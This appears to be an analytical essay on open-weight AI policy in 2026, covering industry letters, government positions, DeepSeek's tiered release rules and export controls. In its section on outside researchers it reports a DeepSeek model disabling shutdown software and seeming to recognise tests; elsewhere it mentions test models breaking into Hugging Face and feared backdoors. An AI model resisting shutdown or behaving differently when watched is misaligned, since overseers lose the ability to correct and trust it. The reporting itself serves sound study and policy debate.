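In 2023 Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, and her colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought some near-future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They also distinguished between the aims behind calls for openness, such as letting outsiders evaluate a model or spreading control over AI, and looked for other ways to achieve each, including special access for auditors.

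The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was more permissive in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The two reports are compatible, since Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models and the NTIA with existing ones. Some of those future models now exist. Open-weight models can build working attacks on software and are months behind the best closed models.

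The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have also changed. When the NTIA reported, Meta had just published Llama 3.1, then the strongest open-weight model. Meta has since kept its flagship Muse Spark closed. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from China. An American rule against publishing weights would now not apply to most of the models it was meant to restrict.

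Kimi K3 made the question urgent. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), within a day of its hosted launch on 16 July it had overtaken Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for coding websites, which no Chinese model had done before. It did less well in broader comparisons. It came tenth on one index of practical tasks, which Claude Opus 5 led, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind the leading closed models overall, and more likely six. Even so, the White House soon hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models.

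### Who holds which position?

The industry responded on 24 July with Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About 25 companies signed it at first, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

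Google and OpenAI signed a day late. Neither publishes its best model, and the letter includes no request that they do, so a company can sign it and still keep its frontier weights private. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, OpenAI is reportedly still lobbying against open weights. Other signatories have more obvious commercial reasons for signing. Shepard (2026) points out that wider adoption of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips.

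Two days before that letter, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They feared that a ban would weaken American start-ups and give the largest AI companies a monopoly.

Anthropic didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, he instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety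 tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Such tests could still effectively ban companies from publishing some models, since a model that passes as a hosted service might fail if its weights were released. Amodei's position is therefore less permissive than his opening statement suggests, though the tests would apply equally to American and Chinese companies.

The US government objects more to models being Chinese than to their weights being open. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights. A year later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government would examine whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could sanction them for it, as Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reported. *Red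 Lines* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS on the day of the June directive against Anthropic, had called China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to national security. It counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

China's government supports open weights with some reservations. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about AI's advance. RedMonk describes open weights as one way China aims to achieve AI supremacy by 2030, and says that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu receive support from sources that include a state fund of about $8 billion.

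The European Union regulates models according to capability. Its AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish weights under a free licence, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters in use times the number of training tokens. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is probably above the threshold. Moonshot would then have to evaluate and secure the model, but could still publish it.

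### Do outside researchers need the weights?

The signatories argue that publishing weights can make AI safer because many people can then examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and suggest a repair. The comparison is limited because nobody can find a mistake in a model by reading 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer can find one in a line of code. Someone who improves a model's safeguards also can't change the copies other people already have, whereas an update to a program can reach most users.

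Outsiders can also learn a good deal without the weights. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model in October through the public API that any customer can use. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. A company with a closed model could permit the same test.

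But Fangcun noticed that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use. Somebody testing through an API can do little about this, but a researcher with the weights can look for the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it and rerun the test. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* also noted that limited access to a closed model's inner workings can hinder independent researchers. A developer could allow such experiments on its own servers, but it would choose who ran them and could stop them at any time.

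The objection is that researchers may discover a danger too late to act on it. If a researcher finds a way to get a hosted model's help in designing a pathogen, the developer can add a filter the same day. With public weights, the developer couldn't add a filter to existing copies, so the main effect of the discovery would be to show their owners what to try.

The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Amodei disputes the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He is probably right about safeguards that depend on monitoring, which only a host can run. His argument is weaker for safeguards built into the weights, because researchers have to attack those directly to find out whether they last. But much of that work can use smaller or older models, so independent research is a strong reason to publish capable weights but a weaker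 reason to publish the newest ones.

### Private use and the loss of monitoring

According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or barred it from government devices by early 2025 because of how it managed data. A ministry that instead downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers needn't send DeepSeek anything. The same applies to a hospital with patient records or a law firm with confidential files, whichever country the model comes from.

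Officials also worry that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors that leak users' information, though nobody has offered solid evidence of this, according to Albergotti. Running the weights on computers without an internet connection would largely prevent such leaks. It is harder to protect against a model that writes software or controls other programs, because a flaw it inserted could do damage later.

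Cost is a second attraction. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, had a list price of $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, according to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost about $2.44 with V4-Pro and $11 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek offers this price on its own servers, so customers don't need the weights to benefit. But publishing the weights helps keep the price low, because other companies can host the model and undercut DeepSeek if it charges more.

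Some American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reported that Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company was relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as fast and cheap. Other organisations still avoid Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons.

Low prices may not last if publishing weights doesn't pay. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, has said that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often lack a clear business model. Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips, and Alibaba by selling cloud services, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer other ways to recover it. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to K3 than to K2. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter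 version. A customer with a copy of a model can keep it, but may still depend on one supplier for the next one.

The privacy that published weights give users also prevents developers from monitoring for misuse. Amodei says AI companies know from their usage data that people already try to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Nobody would see such an attempt on a private copy. A developer can't limit this privacy to honest users because it doesn't know who they are.

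This trade-off is worthwhile for most uses, because nobody needs to monitor a hospital summarising its records. Losing the ability to monitor use matters when a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For such a model, the customer-held logs that Anthropic is preparing would give an honest company much of the privacy it wants, though not complete independence from its supplier.

### Defenders and attackers with the same model

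When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to work out quickly what the models had done. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that his colleagues first tried Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't identify their work as defensive. They then turned to GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva.

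This is the best real case so far for the argument that defenders need open weights. GLM-5.2 was about a month old and some months behind the best closed models, but it was good enough for the job and nobody had to approve its use. The attacks came from closed models that the public couldn't use, which supports the signatories' point that closed systems can fail too.

It is also only one case, and the account comes from Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open models and which signed the July letter. Vetted access to an unfiltered closed model might have worked as well if Hugging Face had already had it. But organisations often don't apply for such access until they need it, and even Anthropic's two-day target for a decision is slow during a break-in. A permanent emergency line for defenders would remove part of the need for open weights.

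Low prices give defenders another reason to use open models, though attackers pay the same low prices. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that Rayan Krishnan, who runs the testing company Vals, thinks the low cost of DeepSeek's model gives security teams a strong incentive to choose it over closed ones. It also reports that limits on closed models may therefore achieve less than their developers had hoped.

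Defenders far outnumber attackers, but which side gains more from an open-weight model depends more on how many organisations install repairs, and how soon, than on how many have the model. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same flawed program and 900 of them use the model to find and repair the flaw. A single gang with the same model could still attack all of the other 100.

Open weights are harder to justify when the risk is biological. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. Critics reply that making a biological or nuclear weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. Those obstacles are a good reason to doubt that today's models make such attacks easy, but they are less reassuring about published weights, because people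 will still have the weights when laboratory equipment is cheaper and other software is better.

Hugging Face's experience is therefore a reason to publish models that are strong at cyber defence, but it can't justify publishing one that would also be good at helping people make pathogens. A developer would have to show separately that the model was safe in biology, or filter the relevant material out of its training data.

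### A model that no foreign government can switch off

The US directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came on 12 June and cited a possible way round their cyber safeguards. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and marketed it as a model without borders that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, based on Qwen.

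The timing was excellent advertising for Zhipu, though neither model can have been a reaction to the directive, since both must have taken much longer than two days to prepare. A Brazilian hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have had no interruption, and a decision in Beijing would not interrupt it either.

This independence has limits. A country that runs K3 on rented American servers no longer depends on others for the model, but it still depends on them for computers. To be independent, it needs its own chips and electricity, and enough engineers to keep the system running. It also needs a successor when the model becomes outdated, and the developer may decide not to publish one.

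The opposing concern is that publishing the weights gives everyone else the same independence. If Brazil can keep a model against the wishes of the United States, so can a government that wants to track dissidents or attack its neighbour's power grid. No licence that lets any country download the weights can prevent this.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to secure lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks such a model would be equally dangerous whether or not its weights were open, and that the most dangerous one may be trained in secret for the state's own use. This argument is convincing for China, which can train its own models, but less so for poorer authoritarian states, which could get a capable model only if somebody else published or sold one.

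A model somewhat behind the frontier is often enough for this kind of independence, as it is for national influence. Rio's government, for example, didn't need the world's most capable hacking model to run public services.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek had published nearly all its large models before December 2026, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. Its new policy keeps publication as the normal course but makes it conditional on how a model compares with its rivals. IT之家 gives the conditions for each level:

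| Level | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the world frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows a sufficient safety margin and records it internally |

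DeepSeek's red lines are the limits it has set on how dangerous its models may be. In a red-line analysis, the company examines how close a model comes to those limits. The safety margin is the distance between the limits and the risk that remains after all precautions.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says DeepSeek assigns separate levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model could be L3 in cyber, L2 in manipulation and L1 in biology. Since one file contains all these abilities, the strictest level would presumably determine whether DeepSeek can publish it. DeepSeek could still sell access to a model whose weights it had to withhold, because the hosted service is a separate channel.

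The policy would probably have changed little so far. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 trailed the best American models when it came out. If its results in the four risk areas followed the same pattern, V4 would have been L1 or L2. The policy will matter more if DeepSeek catches up.

### What happens when a rival publishes a stronger model?

A model's level depends on other companies' models, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 80 on a cyber test (an invented score) and keeps its weights private.

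| Event | Strongest open-weight model | World frontier | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes its model | 70 | 78 | L3 |
| An American company launches a stronger closed model | 70 | 85 | L2 |
| Another Chinese company publishes stronger weights | 82 | 85 | L1 |

If DeepSeek reassesses its model after each of the two events, the conditions for publishing it become easier to meet both times. The second change is easier to defend, by ordinary marginal-risk reasoning. Anyone who wants to attack a network can now download a model that scores 82, so publishing another that scores 80 adds little risk.

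The change from L3 to L2 makes less sense. Attackers can't download the American model, and its filters may block them if they use the hosted version. DeepSeek's weights would still be the most capable that anyone could run privately, and almost as dangerous as before. The frontier moves every few weeks, so a model could lose its L3 status almost immediately.

DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis at L2. This is the policy's best protection, because a rival's launch can change the level without changing how much danger DeepSeek accepts. At L1 that protection seems to disappear. If a careless company published a model that helped people make pathogens, DeepSeek could publish a slightly less capable one without first checking it against its own red lines. Each such release might add little, but it would give attackers another model to work with and make the first one even harder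 to suppress.

The levels would also work badly if open-weight models caught up completely. Suppose the strongest open-weight model and the strongest closed model both scored 85. No model could then score between them, so L2 would disappear. A DeepSeek model that scored 84 would be L1, with the lightest conditions, while one that scored 85 would be L3 and normally stay private, even though benchmark scores can easily vary by a point between runs.

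DeepSeek could solve most of these problems by requiring a red-line analysis for any model that scores above a fixed threshold in cyber or biology, whatever its rivals had published. It would then use the comparison with rivals only to decide how much evidence it needed. Publishing the evidence for any L3 exception would also help, because the present rule requires only an internal record, so outsiders would have to trust that the safety margin existed.

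DeepSeek also has to work out where the frontier is. It can test open-weight models itself, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, and the best internal models at American companies are secret. If DeepSeek relies on public models alone, it may err on the side of caution by placing the frontier too low and classifying its own model too strictly.

### Can the law still act once people have copies?

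The June directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the only copies of its models and could turn them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose this control on publication, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The possible measures affect different people:

| Measure | Whom it can stop | What it misses |
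|---|---|---|
| A rule against publishing | Developers at home, before release | Foreign developers and existing copies |
| A ban on domestic use | Companies that obey the law | Criminals and users abroad |
| Orders to websites and cloud companies | People who need somebody else's servers | Copies on private hardware |
| Sanctions on a developer | Its foreign customers and suppliers | Weights it has already published |
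| Export controls on chips | Developers of later models | Existing models and chips made elsewhere |

The United States has twice come close to controlling weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. It exempted published weights because the administration judged that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. According to Just Security, the intense backlash against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, helps explain the exemption. The Trump administration began to rescind the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. According to Lawfare, the directive against Anthropic was the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

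A rule against publishing would also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as protected speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers weights. A programmer can learn an idea by reading code but can learn very little by reading weights. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a particular model proven to be dangerous than for restricting open weights in general.

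*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on domestic use is the easiest to picture, since banks and manufacturers would comply, but it would do the least to stop attackers. An inspector would struggle to prove that a company's renamed and retrained model came from a forbidden one.

Enforcement is sometimes easier when a model is large. Running K3 takes about sixteen data-centre GPUs, and few criminals own those. A law could require cloud companies to check who was renting that much computing power and why. But some customers would then rent in other countries, and the law wouldn't affect smaller models that fit on a single machine. The checks would therefore work best against the largest models in the first months after release, before people compress them or publish smaller ones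 with similar skills.

Controls on chips affect models that haven't been trained yet. Amodei relies on them heavily because he believes China can't overtake the United States without American chips. Critics think the controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry, and DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once developers around the world share and adapt open weights.

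The law can do most before a model's weights are published. A government could require every developer whose model exceeds a certain capability to modify it as an attacker would, test the modified version, and submit the results before releasing the weights. Amodei accepts that such a system would need China's participation to be fully effective. There seems to be some hope of that, because DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, has described in its policy tests that it thinks a developer should carry out. Without an agreement between countries, strict rules in one country would mainly change where the strongest open-weight models come from.

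### Publishing later, or publishing less

A developer can postpone the decision by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. In the earlier worked example, open weights added 6 units of harm a month, while general access with safeguards prevented 2. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months, the totals are:

| Choice (invented figures) | Harm added over six months |
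|---|---|
| Publish at once | 36 |
| Host for 11 days, then publish | about 33 |
| Host for four months, then publish | 4 |
| Host for all six months | −12 |

The second row matches Moonshot's schedule for K3. Eleven days is long enough to find technical faults and sell some subscriptions, but it removes less than a tenth of the added harm. A delay of four months removes nearly all of it, because the weights are the most capable available for only two months.

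Delays in publishing weights have been getting longer, and RedMonk found that the reasons for them have shifted across the industry from safety reviews towards commercial judgement. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published the weights of a later model, Behemoth. A commercial delay still shortens the period of added risk, but a developer could get much more from it by letting outsiders try to remove the safeguards, warning the maintainers of software the model can attack, and cancelling publication if the results were bad.

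The figures would change if every developer waited for a rival to publish first. An equally capable open-weight model would appear much later, or never, so the risk from the first publication would last longer. The delay would also protect people for longer, but universities and poorer countries would have to wait for the benefits. A common waiting period, counted from each model's hosted launch, would avoid this standoff and stop a company from gaining an advantage by publishing early.

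A developer can also publish the weights of a smaller model and offer the larger one only as a hosted service. Alibaba's split licence for Qwen 3.8-Max is a commercial version of this idea, but people can ignore the licence's restrictions on the larger model. A version designed for safety would withhold the larger model's weights.

Escrow might be enough for customers who mainly fear losing their supplier. The developer would deposit the weights with an independent institution, which would keep the service running for existing customers if the developer closed or if it withdrew the service for reasons other than safety. A hospital, for example, could keep using the model without the weights being published. The institution would need strong security. It would also need the protection of more than one country, or a single government could still shut the service down, as the US government did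 in June.

However long a developer delays publication, it shouldn't promise a fixed date. A company that has promised weights to customers and investors may feel bound to deliver them even after worrying test results. It would be safer to announce the earliest possible date and the tests the model must pass first.
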